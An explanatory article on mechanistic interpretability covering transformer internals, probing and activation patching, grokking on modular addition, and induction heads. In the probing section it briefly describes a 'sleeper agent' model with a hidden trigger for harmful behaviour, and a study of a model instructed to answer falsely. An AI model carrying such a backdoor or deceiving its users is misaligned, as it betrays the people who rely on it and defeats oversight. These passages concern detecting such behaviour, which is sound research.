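# How neural networks organise what they learn into features and circuits

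## Features, circuits and how researchers test for them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. What the function does depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the general shape of the function and a procedure for adjusting the weights, but they don't choose the weights directly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what a trained network learned by examining the numbers it computes between input and output.

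The research programme in its present form began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on an image classifier. *Zoom In* proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. It labelled all three claims speculative.

### How training sets the weights

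Training needs a dataset, a loss (a number that measures how badly the network does on that data) and a rule for changing the weights. The weights start out random. At each step a computer works out the gradient of the loss, which records for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In a language model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next in the training text. The rule has no term for grammar, arithmetic or anything else the network might need to represent, so whatever internal organisation appears is a by-product of lowering the loss.

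*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and activation at every step of training, which is more than most sciences can do with the things they study. Training is still hard to understand because a very large number of weights change together, each in a way that depends on the others, and nothing in the resulting network is labelled.

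### What a transformer does to a token

The language models behind Claude and ChatGPT are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

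Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. If h is the vector at one position, a layer performs two additions in turn:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step also uses the vectors at earlier positions. Both formulas leave out a rescaling operation that matters little here. At any depth, the vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Layers "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector.

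Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at another position measures how well the two match. A softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, called the output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that this process consists of two separable operations. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information is moved. Researchers can study either operation on its own.

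The MLP layer handles each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original transformer, σ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Since σ acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are a natural place to look for meanings. The residual stream, however, could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect meanings to correspond to its individual coordinates.

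After the last layer, the unembedding matrix multiplies the vector at the final position to produce a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer can use earlier context only through its attention heads.

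### Features and circuits

A network's activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there for a particular input. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, and a feature is a single property that the network represents in this way. For example, a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the token "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024).

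The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction d in the space of activations, so that an activation is roughly a sum, h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, where each α is the strength of one feature on the present input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept takes this form, from a weaker one in which only some do. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, because researchers have also found features that spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that depend on nonlinear structure. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (polysemantic neurons), and a network may store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

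Some definitions of "feature" are also stricter than others. Rai and colleagues require only that the activations encode a property people can interpret. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature affect the model's behaviour, so under their definition decoding alone is not enough to show that something is a feature.

A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the connections between them, that performs an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, the nodes of a circuit were features and the edges were weights. Later work on transformers also treats whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. Some researchers look for the parts that support a capability across a set of prompts. Others trace the computation on a single prompt, and the circuit they find may not explain the model's behaviour on other prompts.

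The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Simon and colleagues list the working assumptions on which many researchers proceed in its absence:

1. The network encodes the variables of its computation in its activations, as features.
2. Successive layers transform and combine these features in structured circuits.
3. Taken together, the circuits implement algorithms that people can describe at some level.

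Any of these could be false of a given network. It might hold a variable in a form that no simple readout can recover. A layer might mix thousands of small contributions, with no compact set of connections to pick out. Someone might even trace a circuit completely and still have no description of it shorter than the list of its weights.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is true. They keep the network fixed, run it on many labelled inputs, record the activation h at a chosen layer, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. Then they score the probe on inputs they didn't use to fit it. A high score means that a linear function can recover the property from the activations.

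Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), covers both the promise and the shortcomings of this popular method. One shortcoming is that a probe can do well on parts of speech just by memorising which label goes with which word. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they give every word a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and compare the scores. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, its high score is very little evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

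A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use, and this possibility is harder to rule out. In experiments on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that models encode some properties incidentally. Probes recovered a property well above chance even when its values were random noise. They recovered less of it from smaller models, which did the main task just as well, as one would expect if the models encoded the property without using it.

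Low scores are ambiguous too, since the property may be absent or encoded nonlinearly. Researchers can use a more flexible probe, but a flexible enough probe may compute the property rather than detect it in the network.

Sometimes researchers only need to detect that a feature is present, as when they want an accurate alarm for harmful behaviour and don't need it to explain anything. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. A linear detector picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent (the chance that it ranks a triggered input above an ordinary one), although the data used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

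### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change it in the middle of a run and watch the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Researchers can also ablate a single direction in an activation and leave the rest unchanged.

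Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved version. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", the layer's output carried information about the landmark and later parts of the network used it. Repeating the test for every layer shows where in the network this happens. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment does not pick out the parts of the network that handle English grammar or the fact that the sentence is about a place, all of which an ablation would damage as well.

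The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions as in ten thousand. Take an activation h = (3, 1) and a feature with direction d = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The reading, or strength of the feature on this input, is the dot product:

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

To ablate the feature, researchers subtract 2.6 × d = (1.56, 2.08) from h. That leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose reading along d is zero. If the same feature has a reading of 0.5 on another input, they can patch that reading in by adding 0.5 × d = (0.3, 0.4) to the ablated vector, which gives (1.74, −0.68). The rest of the network then computes its output from the altered vector.

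A probe only measures the reading of 2.6, while the interventions test whether anything downstream depends on it. But an intervention can affect other features too. The ablation changed both coordinates, so if a second feature lay along (1, 0), its reading would have fallen from 3 to 1.44, and a change in the output might be due to that feature instead. Careful studies therefore also remove random directions or components of the same size and compare the results. Setting the feature to zero can cause another problem. If the feature never normally falls below 0.5, the ablated vector is unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Using a reading from a real run instead of zero reduces this risk.

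The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. Patching activations from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works and breaking A has no effect. Real models also contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, backup heads that normally contribute little take over, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component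 was not contributing.

The same logic extends to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted run. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is corrupted could change how results are interpreted. Strictly speaking, any patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

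### When probes and interventions disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both probing and patching to a 12-layer vision transformer that they had trained to count squares and rectangles. The model keeps a vector for each patch of the image and one extra vector, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those vectors left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object patches, but replacing an object's vector in a one-object image with the same object's vector from a two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers attention has stopped passing information from the patches to the CLS token, so the count stored in the patches is no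 longer used. The network is small and the images are artificial, but a single clear case is enough to show that a model may not use information that a probe can decode, and may use information that the probe misses.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output looks less absolute in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction of a truth probe into features, then ranked the features both by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, against 6 per cent for an equal number of features that ranked high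 only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Some of that difference is expected, because the shared features were selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. On statements not used in the ranking, ablating shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers and ablating probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. The probe-only features thus had an effect well above random, but a high rank for alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features affected the answer.

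### What to ask of a claimed mechanism

Anyone who explains how a network does something should be able to say what it represents and in what form, such as a single neuron, a direction, a curved surface or something spread over several layers. They should also be able to name the heads, neurons or later features that read this representation, and the operation those parts carry out. Explanations of how training produced the mechanism are often limited, because interpretability researchers, as Simon and colleagues observe, have put more effort into describing finished mechanisms than into explaining how and why they form. The evidence for an explanation is much stronger if the researchers intervened on the representation as well as decoding it, if random interventions of the same size did less, and if the result held on inputs that they had not used to find it.

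## Modular addition in a small network

In modular addition, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. A twelve-hour clock adds hours mod 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it shows 1. For a given p there are only p² possible pairs of a and b, so researchers can train a small network on some pairs and test it on all the others. They can probably explain what a trained network computes, and how training led it there, more fully for this task than for any other.

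### Grokking

Interest in the task began with *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of modular arithmetic and other operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run on division mod 97, the network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning on the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. Power and colleagues called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

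The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes to training. On x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted training time, even with 95 per cent of the table in the training set.

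Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and in models other than neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also found ways to remove it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a circuit has just formed, and checking whether one has requires looking inside the network.

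### Numbers as angles

Power and colleagues had a first hint of what was inside. When they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a ring. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm for a one-layer transformer with p = 113, four attention heads and 512 neurons, which they had trained on 30 per cent of the pairs. The algorithm has three steps:

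1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which amounts to rotating one point by the angle of the other. The identity for the cosine is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
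3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each number is worth a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, and after removing a full turn, 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. With equal weights, the score of each answer c is the sum over k of cos(2πk(2 − c)/7):

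| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| k = 2 | −0.901 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| k = 3 | 0.623 | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer beats its neighbours 1 and 3 by only 0.377, and a little noise in the network could reverse the order. Different wrong answers come closest at frequencies 2 and 3. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, the right answer has a total of 3 and every wrong answer has a total of −0.5.

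For p = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies, and the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding also contained a sixth, but later layers made no significant use of it. Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of values as a sum of waves. A feature that varies over the input numbers as a wave of one frequency is called a Fourier feature. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the matrix from neurons to logits with an error under 0.55 per cent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the neuron's variance.

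The interventions supported this interpretation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues erased the ten corresponding directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. Few circuits found since have passed tests of necessity and sufficiency as clearly.

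### How 512 neurons compute one sum

Nanda and colleagues' account does not explain how a layer of simple neurons multiplies cosines. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answered this for a simpler network without attention in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. The network has 512 neurons and adds numbers modulo p = 23. They mostly trained it on all 529 pairs of inputs, because this makes training more stable and the result easier to interpret. Each neuron has one input weight θ[j] and one output weight ξ[j] for every number j. Given inputs x and y, the neuron adds θ[x] and θ[y], sets the sum to zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by ξ[j] to get its contribution to answer j.

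After training, both lists of weights were nearly perfect waves of the same frequency:

θ[j] = α cos(ωj + φ)

ξ[j] = β cos(ωj + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ measure how far each wave is shifted, and ω is 2πk/23 for the neuron's frequency k. Together, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies that exist for p = 23. In every neuron the output phase was twice the input phase, ψ = 2φ.

The doubling has a simple explanation. When a neuron adds its two input weights, trigonometry gives

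θ[x] + θ[y] = 2α cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

The sum x + y has already appeared, but at half the angle it needs. Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, so if the neuron squared its input, it would produce a wave in ω(x + y) + 2φ. Output weights with phase 2φ then cancel the 2φ. For a squaring neuron, the contribution to answer j is proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

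The first term in the brackets is the signal, which does not depend on φ. The other two are noise that does depend on φ, so neurons with different phases have different errors. Four neurons of equal size with phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are enough to cancel both noise terms exactly. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle.

ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. The linear half cancels across neurons with varied phases, leaving the |z| term, which isn't a square but is symmetric about zero like z². To test this, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network without training it further. With |z|, z² or z⁴, the network still got every answer right. With z or z³, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing.

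The factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) does not cancel, so a neuron's contribution is small for some pairs (x, y). Even when every frequency is present, the factor leaves false peaks at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 4 mod 7, these are at 10 mod 7 = 3 and 8 mod 7 = 1. In He et al.'s formula for an idealised network, the right answer scores 2.5 in suitable units, the two false peaks 0.75 each and the remaining answers −1. The right answer still scores highest, and as the network's weights grow, the softmax gives it a probability close to 1.

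### Competition between frequencies

At the start of training a neuron's weights are random, so its Fourier transform contains a bit of every frequency. He and colleagues analysed how one comes to dominate, using squaring neurons and very small initial weights. Under those conditions each frequency in each neuron develops independently of all the others. If α and β are its input and output amplitudes and D = 2φ − ψ is the misalignment of its phases, then approximately

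dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

while D itself moves towards zero. Larger amplitudes grow faster and speed up the alignment, and better alignment speeds up the growth. The winner is usually a frequency that happened to start out relatively large and well aligned. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and they proved that when all amplitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability.

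A small head start matters a great deal. With phases already aligned and α = √2β, the two equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², whose solution is β = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t). Suppose one frequency starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, to 1.1, the second has only reached 0.1, and a lead of 10 per cent has become a factor of eleven. (The equations stop being accurate as the weights grow, so this only illustrates the early race.)

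The proof covers neurons that square their input, but He and colleagues report that networks of these neurons often train unstably because a few neurons outgrow the rest. Their result for ReLU neurons is weaker. A neuron that starts with a single frequency approximately keeps it, with some leakage into multiples of that frequency.

### Why the data favour waves

He and colleagues write the weights as waves before they analyse the training. That is reasonable once somebody has found waves in a trained network, but it doesn't explain why training produces waves rather than another pattern. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from the training data instead.

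When a = 2 and p = 7, the answers for b = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 0, 1, which is the list of b values shifted by two places. A different a gives a different shift. Wang and colleagues show that while the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data through exactly these shifts. Shifting a wave changes its phase but keeps its frequency, whereas shifting a spike moves it to a different position. In linear algebra terms, the waves are the common eigenvectors of all the shifts. The gradient therefore acts on each frequency separately, and the equations for the competition can be derived without assuming that waves matter.

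Their equations also include weight decay. For one frequency in one neuron, let u, v and w be complex numbers that record the amplitude and phase of the weights for a, for b and for the output. The output weights then change as

dw/dt ≈ Cuv − λw

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay, and u and v follow similar equations. The growth term is a product of two small numbers, while the decay term is proportional to w itself. If all three start too small, decay wins and they shrink towards zero. Above a threshold, growth runs away. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw in networks with p = 113, where most neurons shrank to almost nothing and a few grew, nearly all of them with one dominant frequency. With no weight decay, their network memorised its training data and got none of the test pairs right. With too much, it could not learn at all.

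Wang and colleagues also applied the theory to XOR to test whether it could explain more than waves. XOR compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, and the corresponding operations on the data have different common eigenvectors, called Hadamard patterns, which have only two values, one positive and one negative. In networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew concentrated on single Hadamard patterns, as predicted.

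The approximation describes the dominant part of the gradient in one regime of training, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout. They compared a simplified model with a real network of 50 neurons for p = 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified model predicted the same frequency for 93 per cent of those. The theory also requires an activation function with a squared term near zero. The tanh function has none, and Wang and colleagues' tanh networks generalised poorly, as expected. But other tanh networks have learned modular addition almost perfectly, so there must be a way to learn it that the leading terms do not capture.

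### When the algorithm forms

The grokking network learned its algorithm gradually, even though its test accuracy rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished network to track this. At each stage of training, they measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the logits (restricted loss) and with only those five removed (excluded loss). Up to about epoch 1,400, removing the five frequencies made no difference to performance on the training data, so the network was relying on memorised answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly moved, but removing the frequencies harmed training performance more and more, because the network was relying increasingly on the circuit for the training examples. Test loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the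 memorised solution.

Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The generalising circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had already generalised could go back to memorising if trained further on too little data, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

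He and colleagues also found three stages when they trained their network on 75 per cent of the pairs, though the boundaries fall in different places. In the first, up to about step 2,200, the network memorised the training pairs. Because it treats x + y and y + x identically, it also got test pairs right if their mirror image was in the training set, but it failed completely on the rest. Its neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with noise. In the second stage, the dominant frequencies kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. From around step 10,000, weight decay drove almost all of the change, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100 per cent. The total size of the weights kept growing in the second stage, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' run it fell while the circuit was forming. The two networks differ in design and in how much of the data they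 saw, so the details of the timetable probably vary between set-ups.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested how much of the algorithm is present before the network generalises. The networks had p = 97, 256 ReLU neurons and separate weights for a and b. Swaroop extracted only one frequency and three phases from each neuron, then built an idealised network by replacing the learned weights with perfect waves that had those frequencies and phases. For networks that had trained with wrong labels on 30 per cent of their examples and never generalised, this replacement raised accuracy on the test pairs from 0.40 per cent to 95.8 per cent.

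Networks trained on correct labels are the better test of what happens before grokking. When they had just memorised the training set, their test accuracy was 0 per cent, but their idealised versions reached 85.2 per cent. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1 per cent, which is chance, so most of what made the idealised versions work must have come from the trained networks.

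Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That is true of the frequencies and phases, but the idealised network also benefits from the researcher's knowledge that the weights should be clean waves of equal size, which the trained network lacks. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and biases, the idealised versions of networks that had just memorised their training data scored only 37 to 63 per cent. The procedure can also miss an algorithm that is present. It did no better than chance on tanh networks, which reached 99.6 per cent by themselves, because their phases follow a slightly different rule. The safest reading is that the parts of the algorithm appear during memorisation and gradually take over the network's output, but the test score reflects this only near the end. Whether the network "has the algorithm" at the early stage depends on whether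 that means a researcher could extract it or that it determines the network's answer.

Swaroop's weights were also closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to the smooth cosines of earlier studies. The two findings may be similar, because a square wave is a cosine plus smaller waves at three, five, seven and so on times its frequency, and the input weights of He and colleagues' ReLU neurons also contained weaker waves at these odd multiples.

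### The clock and the pizza

If chance affects which algorithm training finds, different runs could end up with different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that they do, at least at one level of description. They compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every position the same constant weight.

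The ordinary transformer used Nanda and colleagues' method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It adds the angles of the two points by multiplying their coordinates, and attention helps because it is a kind of multiplication. The transformer with constant attention used a method they call the pizza. It finds the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint falls in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, but no multiplication.

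The pizza has a characteristic weakness. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the pair 5 and 4 has a midpoint at distance 0.901, but for 5 and 1 the distance is only 0.223. At frequency 2, the distance for 5 and 1 is 0.901, so a second circle rescues the pair that the first can hardly read. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in their network. With a single circle left in the embedding it got 32.8 per cent of answers right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's logits for each circle, against 75 per cent for the clock formula.

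Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza and those with strong attention learned the clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks probably used both methods at once, on different circles. Many fitted neither description. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and around 10 per cent of the deeper ones, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

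In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that these are all versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and the sets have one member in common.

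A prime number like 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar, approximate way. In the table above, the row for k = 1 is positive for the answers 1, 2 and 3, the row for k = 2 for 2, 5 and 6, and the row for k = 3 for 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and they proved that the number of frequencies needed to put the right answer comfortably ahead of the others grows only with the logarithm of p. They examined networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. First-layer neurons were almost always close to simple waves, and in most networks replacing them with exact waves did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use frequencies that divide it.

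Both groups can be right, because they describe different things. McCracken and colleagues describe which answers each neuron supports and how the neurons together single out one answer. Zhong and colleagues describe, at a lower level, how the network gets from the embeddings of two numbers to the sum of those numbers. The lower-level differences are real, since the pizza algorithm's output is less certain when the two numbers are nearly opposite, unlike the clock's. Predicting which inputs a network is likely to get wrong therefore requires the lower-level description, though the higher-level one may be more useful for predicting what the next training run will produce. It is less clear how the higher-level account applies to networks without circular embeddings. Their neurons may fit it too, since neurons can follow simple waves even if the embedding as a whole fails a test for circles,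 but an account loose enough to cover every solution would rule out fewer possibilities.

### Why this case is unusually easy

Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 possible inputs, so they didn't have to worry that their explanation would fail on untested ones. The network was trained on a single task, and one circuit performed all of it. The right answer was always known. The mathematics of periodic functions was also well understood, so once somebody noticed a periodic pattern, they could measure it exactly with a Fourier transform. The symmetry of the task also helped, because it lets frequencies develop separately and makes the equations of training solvable. Language models as a whole have none of these advantages, though they do contain periodic features for numbers.

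Even here, the analysis took a lot of work by hand, and the progress measures apply only to this task. Nanda and colleagues could define them only after they understood the finished network, and they had no way to predict when it would generalise. Other abrupt changes in training, such as the formation of induction heads in language models, are hard to forecast for the same reason. Some basic facts about modular addition are also still unexplained. He and colleagues' network used every available frequency, while Nanda and colleagues' used five out of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding is enough to reduce the number of frequencies from all of them to a handful, but they don't know why.

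## Induction heads and the copying of earlier patterns

The modular addition network had a fixed list of possible inputs, but most of the texts a language model has to continue are new. The next word often depends on something a few lines earlier. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess, even if the name never appeared in the training data. Attention heads called induction heads make this kind of prediction. Given a sequence A B … A, they raise the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues discovered them in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs.

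### Two heads in different layers

A single layer of attention can't do this in general. In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends on the token there and not on its neighbours, so a head can learn to attend to "Dursley" but not to "whatever came after Mrs". Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model combines statistics about pairs of tokens with patterns of the form A … B C, in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B. Many of these patterns copy a token, but only to places where it was already plausible. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of the mistaken "keep … in bay", because separate weights control where it attends and what it predicts.

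The two-layer circuit moves information twice. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley and Mrs", and "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, and copies the identity of the token it finds there into the residual stream. The position of "D" now holds two pieces of information: its own token is "D", and the token before it was "Mrs".
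2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Mrs" computes a query from its own token. Its key matrix reads the previous-token marks, so the query matches the position that carries the mark "Mrs".
3. The head's value matrix reads the token at that position, which is "D", and its output matrix turns this into a higher logit for "D".

The table below uses invented scores of 5 for a match and 0 for everything else. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights in the usual way.

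| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match with the query "Mrs" | Attention from position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | D | Mrs | 5 | 96.7% |
| 3 | urs | D | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | ley | urs | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | and | ley | 0 | 0.7% |
| 6 | Mrs | and | 0 | 0.7% |

Position 1 holds the same token as position 6 but gets almost no attention, because the query matches marks, not tokens. Without the previous-token head, the best match for "Mrs" would be the earlier "Mrs", and a copying head would predict "Mrs Mrs". Once the model has produced "D", the circuit runs again from position 7, where the query "D" matches the mark at position 3 and the head copies "urs". The circuit can repeat a whole name or paragraph this way.

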